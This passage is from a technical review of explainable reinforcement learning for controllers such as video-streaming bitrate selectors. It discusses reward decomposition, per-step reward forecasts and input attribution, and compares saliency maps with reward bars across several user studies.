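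A belief map can differ from a simulation even when neither is wrong. In a pole-balancing task, simulating the controller from a given starting point produced the same run every time, while the belief map spread over many states. Yau and colleagues think the map spread out because the controller received only rounded measurements, which did not identify its exact starting point.

Some controllers reveal more than a table of values does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Their algorithm repeatedly offers an agent two alternative goals. The agent's choices show which goals it is more likely to achieve, and from these the algorithm estimates the environment's transition probabilities. For a true probability P, the error is at most

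√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here, n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.1, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. Richens and colleagues prove that, for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, one can learn nothing useful about these probabilities from the policy.

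The method does not apply to a controller like Pensieve, which has one fixed reward and cannot be given other goals. The proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, but a streaming controller does not observe the state of the network.

CrystalBox avoids the problem by predicting a different quantity, returns that depend only on the finished controller and the environment. Running the controller is enough to sample them. In the maze, one run shows whether the controller goes up or down. But as with the blackjack player, accurate simulations would not reveal a false expectation that led to a bad choice.

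### When the forecast favours another action

If a controller always picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and an accurate forecast gives another action a higher expected return, the controller's estimates must be wrong. Maguro and Aurora learned by policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable when it turns out better than expected, so the actions they choose may not have the highest expected return.

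When CrystalBox ranks another action above the one the controller chose, the prediction may be wrong, especially if the gap is small. Controllers that choose partly at random also sometimes pick actions to which they assign lower probability. If neither explanation applies, the controller may have made a mistake. If the other action's true Q-value is higher, a controller that always took that action in that state and otherwise behaved as before would earn a higher expected return from that state. An engineer can test whether the other action is better by overriding the controller's choice on held-out traces and following the results for more than five steps.

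A controller may also have trained on conditions that differ from real traffic. Maguro's designers used *Plume* to balance its training traces, which gave slow connections more weight than they have in real traffic. In the two-chunk example, a controller trained on 90 per cent fast traces would correctly learn to stay at 1850 kbps for that mix. But if 95 per cent of real connections are fast, a correct forecast would show a higher return for stepping up.

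The reward in training may also differ from the one in the explanation. Maguro's training limited extreme rewards by clipping them and applying the formula

r → sign(r) (√(|r| + 1) − 1) + 0.01 r

With Pensieve's weight of 4.3 per second, the penalty is 4.3 points for a one-second stall and 43 for a ten-second stall. The formula alone reduces these penalties to 1.35 and 6.06, so the longer stall's penalty is only 4.5 times as large. Because the formula applies to the whole reward, the result is no longer a sum of terms for quality, changes in quality and stalling. Return components of the original reward therefore cannot add up exactly to what maguro learned to maximise.

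### What five steps leave out

CrystalBox counts only the first five rewards. With a discount factor γ, these carry a share of 1 − γ⁵ of the total weight.

| Discount factor | Share of weight in five steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.9% | Pensieve and the original Aurora |
| 0.975 | 11.9% | Aurora as retrained for Plume |
| 0.95 | 22.6% | Maguro |
| 0.9 | 41.0% | – |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | A test version of Aurora |

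If every step brought the same reward, the first five steps would account for less than a quarter of maguro's expected return. A CrystalBox total is therefore a poor estimate of the full Q-value. FD_c does not include this error because the sampled returns used for testing also stop after five steps.

The comparison between two actions may be affected much less, because later rewards cancel if both actions lead to similar situations. One example is the state with 5 seconds in the buffer and a bandwidth of 1.9 Mbps. If the controller steps up to 2850 kbps, stalls, and then picks 1200 and 1850 kbps, it has 5.6 seconds in the buffer after three chunks. If it stays at 1850 kbps throughout, it has 5.3 seconds. The stall and the quality changes occur within those three chunks, after which the two futures are almost the same.

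Results from Aurora are indirect evidence that this may also hold in congestion control. The version with a discount factor of 0.5, which puts almost all the weight on the first five steps, eventually performed about as well as the one with 0.99. However, Jay and colleagues trained Aurora only on simulated links with constant capacity, so effects may last longer on real networks.

A large buffer can delay the consequences further. At 1.9 Mbps, each four-second chunk at 2850 kbps takes 6 seconds to download, so the buffer loses 2 seconds per chunk. If the player starts with 15 seconds and the controller keeps choosing 2850 kbps, the first stall comes during the sixth chunk, so a five-step forecast would show no stalling.

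### Rare stalls, rescaled components and old traffic

An average stalling component of −0.43 could mean a one-second freeze in one case out of ten or a tenth-of-a-second freeze every time. Viewers may react differently to the two. The predictor's standard deviation would distinguish them, at 1.29 in the first case and zero in the second.

The standard deviation is of limited help because the predictor assumes a normal distribution. With a mean of −0.43 and a standard deviation of 1.29, a normal distribution puts the probability of a penalty of 4.30 or more at about 1 in 740, when the true probability is 1 in 10. It also gives a 37 per cent chance that the stalling component is positive, which it can never be. An operator worried about rare stalls would need a direct estimate of their probability. The held-out set has few examples for testing such an estimate, because poor network conditions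 are as rare there as in the training traces.

Scaling the returns to the range from 0 to 1 can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose the original returns range over 20 points for quality, 20 for changes in quality and 100 for stalling. In the invented comparison of medium and high quality, the differences were −0.8, +0.3 and +1.3, a total of +0.8 in favour of medium. After scaling, they become −0.040, +0.015 and +0.013, a total of −0.012, which seems to favour high quality. The engineer has to multiply each scaled difference by its original range before adding them. Patel and colleagues also measure their published errors after scaling, so with these ranges an error of 0.01 would mean 0.2 points for quality but a whole point for stalling.

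Low error on held-out traces from the training period also does not guarantee accuracy for viewers years later, because traffic can change. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared Puffer's traffic from April and May 2021 with that from June 2024 and found that the distribution of throughput had changed considerably. Volatile connections and rapidly emptying buffers had become more common, while stable buffers and extreme network degradation had become rarer.

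An operator can detect this for factual actions without a simulator by comparing each forecast with the rewards over the next five chunks. The operator can't make this comparison for counterfactual actions in live traffic, because the controller never takes them.

### Agreement with the controller

Papers on surrogate models, such as decision trees that imitate a controller, also report fidelity, but they usually mean how closely the surrogate's outputs match the controller's. *ReShap* (2026) defines it as the percentage of states in which the two choose the same action. Patel, Han and colleagues use the same kind of measure for Agua, which explains decisions through concepts such as "volatile network conditions". For a streaming controller, Agua matched 98 per cent of the outputs, and the decision tree from Trustee matched 95 per cent. For Aurora, Agua matched 94 per cent and Trustee's tree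 matched 22 per cent.

These percentages cannot be compared with CrystalBox's errors. A surrogate is tested against the controller's output, which researchers can obtain exactly by running the network, whereas CrystalBox predicts an expected return, which they can only estimate from samples. An accurate surrogate and an accurate forecast can also favour different actions. If a controller always picks a bitrate that causes stalls, a surrogate that copies it has a fidelity of 100 per cent even though it predicts no stalls. A perfect forecast would predict the stalls and rank another bitrate higher.

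High agreement between a surrogate and a controller does not show what caused the controller's choices. Patel, Han and colleagues acknowledge that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the controller's actual reasoning when several paths lead to the same output. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. If a streaming controller picks the highest bitrate in 93 per cent of states, a surrogate that always picks the highest bitrate has a fidelity of 93 per cent.

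*DreamTest* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by reporting several kinds of fidelity separately. It uses a learned model to predict how a controller will behave, so that engineers can decide which situations to test in a full simulator. *Action fidelity* measures how well the model reproduces the controller's actions, and *trajectory fidelity* measures how closely the predicted states follow the real ones. The model explained 82 per cent of the variance in the controller's actions in parking, the best result of the three tasks. But its predicted states were also furthest from the real ones in parking, with an error of 0.62 standardised units after 30 steps.

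## Can an explanation also say when rewards will come and which inputs they depend on?

A return component adds up rewards from different times, so an operator can't tell from it when a stall will happen. Suppose that a streaming controller can choose between two bitrates, A and B. With A, the picture will freeze for 1 second during the next chunk. With B, it will freeze for 1.04 seconds during the fifth chunk. With Pensieve's weight of 4.3 and discount factor of 0.99, the discounted stalling rewards are:

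| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Chunk 5 | Stalling component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate A | −4.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.30 |
| Bitrate B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.30 | −4.30 |

A reward difference explanation would show no difference in stalling, but the two forecasts call for different responses. A's stall is only seconds away, while B's comes after four more bitrate choices, so an operator has time to override the controller. B's stall also depends on bandwidth further in the future, so its forecast is less certain. Since CrystalBox's forecasts stop at the fifth chunk, rewards concentrated there suggest that the forecast may be too short.

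The stalling component doesn't show which inputs the forecast depends on either. A value of −4.30 can come from a low buffer, which may refill within a few chunks, or from a slow connection, which may last.

### One expected reward per step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead of by type of reward. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single number with a list. The first N entries are the expected discounted rewards of the next N steps, and the last entry is everything after that:

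q(s, a) = [ E r_t, γ E r_{t+1}, …, γ^{N−1} E r_{t+N−1}, E Σ_{i≥N} γ^i r_{t+i} ]

The entries add up to the Q-value for the same reason that return components do. In the researchers' example, a drone can fly up to collect a treasure worth 4 points or down to collect four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the list for up is [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26], which gives a Q-value of 3.26, and the list for down is [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], which gives 3.52. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so down has the higher Q-value only because its points come sooner.

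The network needs N + 1 outputs per action and a new loss. Suppose that action a in state s has brought the reward r and led to state s'. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for this step is

L = ( q_0(s, a) − r )²

+ Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} ( q_i(s, a) − γ q_{i−1}(s', a') )²

+ ( q_N(s, a) − γ [ q_{N−1}(s', a') + q_N(s', a') ] )²

The targets are the next state's list, discounted once and shifted one place to the right. For example, after the drone's first move down, its list is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0], which becomes [0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0] after discounting. Each entry then moves one place to the right, the last two are added together, and the reward just received, 0, goes in front. This gives the list for the starting position, [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81].

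All entries use the same next action a', the one with the highest total. drQ takes the same precaution with reward components. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the entries, but the network did not learn the correct list, which is unsurprising because many different lists have the same sum.

For longer forecasts, each entry can cover several steps. Six entries of five steps each cover the next 30 steps with far fewer outputs than one entry per step would need, but they show the timing less precisely.

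### Retraining Atari controllers

The researchers started with existing controllers for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and trained a new controller to imitate each one. The new controller learned from a million recorded steps and then from four million steps of its own play. An extra term in the loss pulled its choices towards those of the original.

With 25 single-step entries, the new controllers scored as follows in one run per game:

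| Game | Original controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 387 | 399 |
| Space Invaders | 1324 | 1444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2433 | 2756 |

The extra training may explain the higher scores. Other list lengths and groupings also gave scores close to those of the originals, over three runs each. Training ran about 10 per cent slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, and took around seven hours on one graphics processor.

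However, the result is a new controller. Its Q-values were close to the original's on average, but it may still act differently in a particular state. An operator who wants to know why the original controller caused a stall yesterday would get an explanation of the new controller instead.

In Space Invaders, the list showed a likely reward 6 steps ahead and another 15 steps ahead. Later rewards were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. Training limited rewards to between −1 and 1, so in these games each expected reward was also the probability of scoring at that step.

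Comparing the reward forecasts for two actions shows whether the choice between them changes the amount of reward or only its timing. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing brought a reward sooner than waiting did. After that, the two forecasts were nearly the same, probably because the controller would have fired a moment later anyway.

Pensieve has no Q-values to split. Towers and colleagues also give a version of their method for critics, but it can't compare two bitrates. They leave splitting expected rewards by both time and type to future work.

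### The probability of an event at each step

Temporal policy decomposition can split by both. It also works on a finished controller. As described earlier, it learns a series of estimates Q_{c,h}, each covering the next h steps. Subtracting neighbouring estimates gives the expected reward at step h alone:

O_{c,h}(s, a) = [ Q_{c,h}(s, a) − Q_{c,h−1}(s, a) ] / γ^{h−1}

For bitrate B, the four-step stalling estimate is 0 and the five-step estimate is −4.30. Dividing the difference by 0.99⁴ gives −4.47, the undiscounted penalty for 1.04 seconds of stalling.

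*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* calls these quantities expected future outcomes. An outcome can also be an event, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability that it happens. This would help an operator who worries about rare stalls, because an average stalling component of −0.43 could come from occasional one-second freezes or from a brief freeze every time. The probability of the event "this chunk stalls" is 10 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

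The researchers tested the method on a taxi simulation with added fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the taxi where it is. Running out of fuel incurs a 100-point penalty. In one state with 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi picking up its passenger after four or five steps and dropping them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger only from step 18. The forecast therefore revealed the fuel level at which the controller changes its plan. It also showed a risk of running out of fuel at step 10 when the taxi started with 10 units. The researchers suggest adjusting the penalty if designers want the taxi to refuel in that case too.

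The simulation was small enough to calculate the true probabilities. On average, the predictions were accurate, with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.024 for every type of event. But the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions that the controller chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for the ones it rejected. The researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable, but a contrastive question is about a rejected action, and an operator could ask about one of the cases with a large error. Most errors were underestimates, because the estimates start at zero and each horizon's estimate is trained on the previous horizon's.

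The researchers also argue that nobody can learn the outcome of each step directly from another controller's actions, which is why they subtract. This claim seems too strong, because Towers and colleagues learn the entries directly from single steps, using a loss with its own rule for choosing the next action.

### Dividing a return component among the inputs

The attribution methods described earlier also apply to any network that predicts a return component. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, applied this idea to a simple strategy game, using a controller with a separate network for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. They changed one property of an object at a time, for example by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy, or changing an object's health by 30 per cent, and recorded how much each predicted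 component changed. Such changes are easier to interpret than blurred pixels.

Anderson and colleagues then divided the scores by the highest score found over 16,855 games for each kind of reward and each property. This made the maps equally bright but removed the units, so an input can look important for a kind of reward that hardly affects the decision.

Shapley values keep the units. In the invented comparison of medium and high quality, high quality had a stalling component of −1.40. Suppose that the predictor gives the following values when it knows only some of the inputs:

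| Known inputs | Stalling component of high quality |
|---|---|
| None | −0.50 |
| Buffer level | −1.00 |
| Throughput | −0.70 |
| Both | −1.40 |

Revealing the low buffer lowers the forecast by 0.50 if it is revealed before throughput and by 0.70 if after, so its share is the average, −0.60. Throughput's share is −0.30. The remaining −0.50 of the forecast comes from the stalling that high quality causes in an average state. An operator can read this as "high quality risks stalling, mainly because the buffer is low".

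To explain the choice, an engineer can do the same for every component of both actions and subtract. Suppose that medium quality has a stalling component of −0.10 whatever the inputs are. With invented values for the other two components, the advantage of medium over high quality divides as follows:

| Component | Average state | Buffer level | Throughput | Last bitrate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
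| Quality | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Change in quality | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Stalling | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Total | 0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

The last column is the reward difference explanation, and the bottom row is an ordinary attribution of the gap between the two Q-values. The other cells connect them by showing how much each input contributes to each reward component's difference. In an average state, the two qualities would be equally good. Here, medium is better because the low buffer and slow connection make stalling more likely at high quality. The rows add up because Shapley values meet the condition for sums described earlier, as long as the engineer fills in missing inputs the same way for every component.

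CrystalBox's predictor takes the controller's embedding as input, so the engineer would have to calculate the attribution for the controller's first layers and the predictor together, as one network.

In the terms of Beechey and colleagues, these scores explain a prediction. They show how each input contributed to the forecast, but the controller may have chosen medium quality for another reason. The inputs also differ in whether changing them would affect playback. A fuller buffer would prevent some stalls, which an engineer can confirm by starting rollouts with 12 seconds of video instead of 5. Past throughput is only evidence about the connection, so changing its recorded value would change the forecast but not the bandwidth that follows.

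Towers and colleagues calculated a separate saliency map for each future reward. In one Breakout scene, the forecast for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the forecast for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. This reading is plausible because the remaining bricks limit later rewards. But the researchers did not test it by moving the ball or the bricks, and the Breakout tunnel showed how easily a plausible reading of a map can be wrong.

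### Learning which parts of the state matter for each reward

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found a less plausible saliency map in the Atari game Gopher, where the player earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for hitting the gopher. In one state, the map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard. The researchers call this a causal fallacy, because the score changes as a result of filling holes. When they also trained the network to predict the immediate reward, the map for that prediction highlighted more relevant areas, such as the ground and the player's figure, though imprecisely.

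The map may still have been right about the network, because the network could have been using the score as a clue. The controller in Amidar played worse when researchers changed its score display. Researchers could test whether this network also relied on the score by hiding the scoreboard and recalculating the component.

Lu and colleagues instead try to prevent such links during training. For each kind of reward, their method learns a mask that keeps some parts of the state and suppresses the rest. Training has four aims:

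- **Sufficiency:** the rewards predicted from the masked states must add up to the real reward.
- **Sparsity:** each mask should keep as little as possible.
- **Orthogonality:** different masks should keep different information.
- **Invariance:** the network's representation of the state should stay the same when something known to be irrelevant changes, such as the displayed score.

One version, R-Mask, gives the controller the whole state and uses the masks only to predict immediate rewards. The other, Q-Mask, has the controller learn each return component from the masked state alone.

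In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask learned separate masks for ghosts, energy pills and dots. To measure how much information the masks removed, the researchers compared the controller's choices with and without them. The choices matched in 85 per cent of cases in Gopher but only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. When the masks were not trained to be sparse and orthogonal, agreement in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88 per cent, but the masks kept almost the whole screen. The sparse, orthogonal masks therefore left out information that the controller used.

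In the Atari games, R-Mask produced more distinct masks than Q-Mask. But in a small grid world with a monster and a treasure, where the researchers knew the correct masks, Q-Mask came closer to them.

Streaming would be a hard case for this method because buffer level and throughput affect the rewards for both future picture quality and stalling. Orthogonality would push the masks to divide information that both predictions need. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that interdependent rewards cause difficulties. Because R-Mask predicts immediate rewards, its stalling mask would also explain only a stall during the next chunk.

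*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) looks for causal links between features without retraining the controller. It records features chosen by experts over many episodes. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how raising one would change the other at the next recorded change, with the remaining features held equal. The method keeps a link if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign. In a strategy game, it linked barracks to more ranged units, and ranged units to fewer heavy enemy units.

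Zhang and colleagues do not split returns or predict when rewards will come, but a graph like theirs for streaming might link a low buffer to stalling. Their method assumes that the recorded features include every common cause. This assumption fails for bandwidth because, when a train enters a tunnel, throughput falls and the video stalls, but no recorded feature represents the tunnel.

### Using these methods on a finished streaming controller

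| Source | What the method adds | Works on a finished controller? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Expected reward at each step | No, requires retraining | Atari games |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* | Expected reward or probability of an event at each step | Yes | Taxi simulation with random traffic |
| *TalkToAgent* | Reward at each step, split by type | Yes, with a simulator | Water tanks with changing targets |
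| Anderson and colleagues | Inputs that affect each component | Yes, if a network predicts the components | Strategy game |
| Lu and colleagues | Parts of the state linked to each reward | No, learns during training | Atari games and a grid world |
| Zhang and colleagues | Causal links between features | Yes | Strategy game, Pong and two simple control tasks |

None of these tests used recorded traces of outside conditions. The taxi's traffic is an outside process, but the chance of getting stuck is the same at every step, so past traffic doesn't help predict future traffic. Bandwidth is different, because a slow connection often stays slow.

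*TalkToAgent* comes closer to explaining both when rewards will come and which inputs they depend on. In its water-tank example, two pumps feed four tanks, and the controller has to keep two of the tanks at target levels that change at random every 40 steps. The method runs the trained controller in a simulator and records each part of the reward over time. In one case, the controller first corrected the second tank and then both together. The level in the first tank briefly moved the wrong way, which the total return would not have shown. Reversing the controller's actions reduced this problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second, and overall control got worse.

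*TalkToAgent* also calculates Shapley values, but for the pump voltages instead of the return components. The values showed that the first pump responded mainly to the error in the second tank, but they did not show which input made the forecast for that tank poor.

For streaming, CrystalBox would need only a small change to show when rewards will come. Its rollouts already contain the rewards for each of the next five chunks, which it adds up before training. An engineer could keep them separate and train 15 outputs instead of three, one for each reward component in each chunk. The exploratory rollouts would also cover actions the controller rejected. An operator could then see from the fifth chunk's stalling output that bitrate B risks a stall five chunks from now, and attributing that output to the inputs could show how much of the forecast comes from the low buffer. The engineer would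 have to test each output on held-out traces, since stalls in any particular chunk are even rarer than stalls somewhere in the next five.

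## Do people understand a controller better from expected rewards or from saliency maps?

Fifteen separate forecasts would give an operator more detail than three, but they could be harder to read. User studies can test this, though few researchers run them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Their own study compares reward forecasts with saliency maps on the same task.

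### Guessing what a controller is trying to do

Towers and colleagues trained four controllers to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill and each ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step alive.

The experiment had 100 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing website Prolific. Each question showed an explanation of one controller's decision, and participants chose which of four goals the controller was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

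| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past play | A video of the controller in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A graph and a description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| SARFA | A saliency map of the inputs most relevant to the next action | 22.5% |

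With 400 answers, guessing would usually score within about four points of 25 per cent, so the last two results are no better than chance. The reward summaries did better mostly because participants recognised the goal "lose a life" 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with only about 30 per cent for the other three goals.

"Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. The other three goals had positive rewards that differed only in size and timing. Survival brought 0.5 at every step, while pills and ghosts occasionally brought 1. Someone who knew the reward functions and studied the graph could often have told these goals apart, but most participants did not.

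The summaries used temporal reward decomposition, so the graph did not show what each reward was for. In this test, a bar labelled "dots" would have revealed the answer. The low score therefore does not show that people would struggle with return components.

When people saw SARFA's saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the controller whose goal was to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots". A saliency map can show that a ghost affects the controller's actions, but not whether the controller's goal is to eat it, avoid it or run into it. SARFA's maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, but those players already knew the goal of the game and were looking for a good move.

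The videos worked best, perhaps because they showed several seconds of actual behaviour. But participants still recognised "eat dots" only 40.5 per cent of the time, often mistaking it for "eat energy pills and ghosts".

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Participants answered only four questions per explanation, the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. The controllers sometimes pursued their own goals badly. Towers had also helped develop the two methods that did best.

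### Why confidence was a poor guide

Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and later how well they had understood each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct among those answers | Average understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past play | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
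| SARFA | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The videos were the only explanations with which more confident participants were generally more accurate. Participants given descriptions of the next action were right only 21 per cent of the time when they felt very confident. Participants rated these descriptions almost as easy to understand as the videos, but were 24 percentage points less accurate with them. They rated the reward summaries hardest to understand, but had the second-highest accuracy with them.

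People may have rated how easy an explanation was to read rather than how much it revealed about the controller's goal. "Move left" is easy to read, but a controller with any of the four goals might move left. An operator could make the same mistake with a saliency map that highlights the buffer level, by assuming the controller must be trying to prevent a stall.

### Saliency maps and reward bars, separately and together

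In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation in a laboratory, using their strategy game. None of the 124 participants, all from Oregon State University, had taken an AI course or was majoring in computer science. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bar charts of the return components, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the controller would attack, then saw its action and their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described in writing how the controller made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

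Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also made a significant difference when everyone who had seen them, with or without saliency maps, was compared with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086).

The results slightly favour reward bars, but the scoring may have been biased towards them. One of the four main ideas that earned marks was that the controller maximises its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as predictions of its future score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. Saliency maps seemed to help participants notice that the controller behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

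The reward bars also helped some participants find a fault in the controller. It had learned by the drSARSA rule, so its reward estimates accounted for the random attacks on friendly forts that it made during training. After training, it attacked friendly forts only when it had no other choice, but it still predicted heavy losses from such attacks. Eight participants noticed that these predictions were exaggerated. All eight had seen reward bars, but they were only about one in eight of the participants who had.

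Neither explanation consistently helped participants predict actions, and no group improved over time. At one decision, the controller chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly. At another, it attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and about two-thirds of those who predicted this attack had seen reward bars. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. Participants predicted each action before seeing its explanation, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier decisions.

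Using both explanations also took a lot of effort. The group with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues report that participants who saw reward bars gave significantly higher ratings of mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than those who saw only saliency maps.

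*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found that, overall, participants predicted a Pac-Man controller's actions equally well from saliency maps of important objects and from plain screenshots, though results varied widely between scenes.

### Judging a controller's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that reward bars worked better when people had to identify a controller's main priorities. The researchers trained four controllers to drive on a motorway and three to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with different priorities. Participants, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared two kinds of reward at a time, such as those for speeding up and changing lanes. They judged which had higher priority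 for the controller, or whether the two had equal priority. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

Some participants saw reward bars next to still images, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers chose the scenes either at random from the controller's play or with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when the choice of action matters most. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments, but HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man.

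Using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the scenes for the reward bars did not significantly improve results overall, although it may have helped when two priorities were close. One driving controller, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants ranked its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44 per cent with bars and random scenes. With videos alone, they did so 26 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 18 per cent with random scenes.

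Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited reward bars very well. The bars had the same labels as the answers, so participants could often pick the taller bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also used the controllers' Q-values, the same kind of numbers that the bars displayed, to help decide which answers were correct.

The reward components came from HRA, the learning rule that produced predictions of gold the controller would not collect in Cliffworld, so they may not have matched the rewards these controllers would collect. The study tested only whether people could identify the controllers' priorities.

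In 2021, Huber and colleagues combined saliency maps with similar summaries. According to Septon and colleagues, the maps added little to people's understanding. But Huber and colleagues showed the maps in videos, where details are harder to see than in still images, so the kind of explanation may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ.

### Showing what the other action would have led to

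An explanation can also show the consequences of a rejected action directly. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made the driving controller take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for seven more steps. CrystalBox's exploratory rollouts work similarly, but participants here saw a video instead of numbers. The video showed the real car, with a red rectangle marking where it would have gone.

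In the first study, 115 participants each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants tried three kinds and again had to identify the controllers' priorities.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary videos | 31% | – |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

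Combining reward bars with outcome videos was significantly better than using either alone, and the difference between the two single explanations was not significant. Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than guessing, which would be true if participants could also answer that the controller was indifferent, as in the study by Septon and colleagues. But the sample question has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

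The combined version also appears to have shown reward bars for the alternative action, while the bars-only version showed them only for the chosen action. Part of the gain may therefore come from comparing the two sets of bars, as in a reward difference explanation, rather than from the video. Testing reward bars for both actions without the video would show whether this is the case.

Participants did not like the version that helped them most. In the second study, 53 per cent ranked the combination last and 57 per cent ranked the outcome videos first. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from a small study by van der Waa and colleagues, who asked 82 people which of two explanations helped them more. These participants preferred explanations of the whole strategy with plenty of information, but the study did not test whether these improved their understanding.

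Outcome videos work only if the alternative action makes a visible difference. In driving, a car that changes lanes can often change back a moment later. When the researchers chose scenes at random, only the combined explanation did better than guessing in the less informative scenes. The same problem would arise in streaming if the buffer were so full that one chunk at a higher bitrate changed almost nothing. A video of the alternative would also show only one possible future, which might not include a stall even if one was likely.

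### Are contrastive explanations easier to use?

People often explain events by contrast, so an explanation such as "A rather than B" might seem easier to follow. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested a version of this idea. Participants memorised a simple rule followed by a fictional player, Alice, and then used a decision tree to predict the next move of a player in a maze. The complete tree gave every action. The contrastive tree gave an action only where it differed from Alice's and read "same as Alice" everywhere else.

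Participants were significantly faster with complete trees whenever the contrastive tree was large, even if both trees were the same size. When the contrastive tree was the smaller of the two, they took about the same time with either. Contrastive trees were never significantly better in speed, accuracy or perceived difficulty. The researchers suggest that having to remember Alice's rule may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation.

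The researchers excluded 36 of 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who were fairly comfortable with decision trees. The players also followed randomly generated rules rather than rules learned from rewards. People using a reward difference explanation would not have to memorise a second policy, because the chart contains everything needed for the comparison. Still, the experiment shows that leaving out what two policies have in common doesn't necessarily make an explanation easier to use.

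### What the tasks measure

The studies disagree partly because they gave participants different tasks, any of which an operator of a streaming controller might need to do.

| Task | Equivalent question in streaming | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an action | Which bitrate will the controller choose next? | The policy in the present state |
| Identify a goal | Which reward was the controller trained on? | The reward function |
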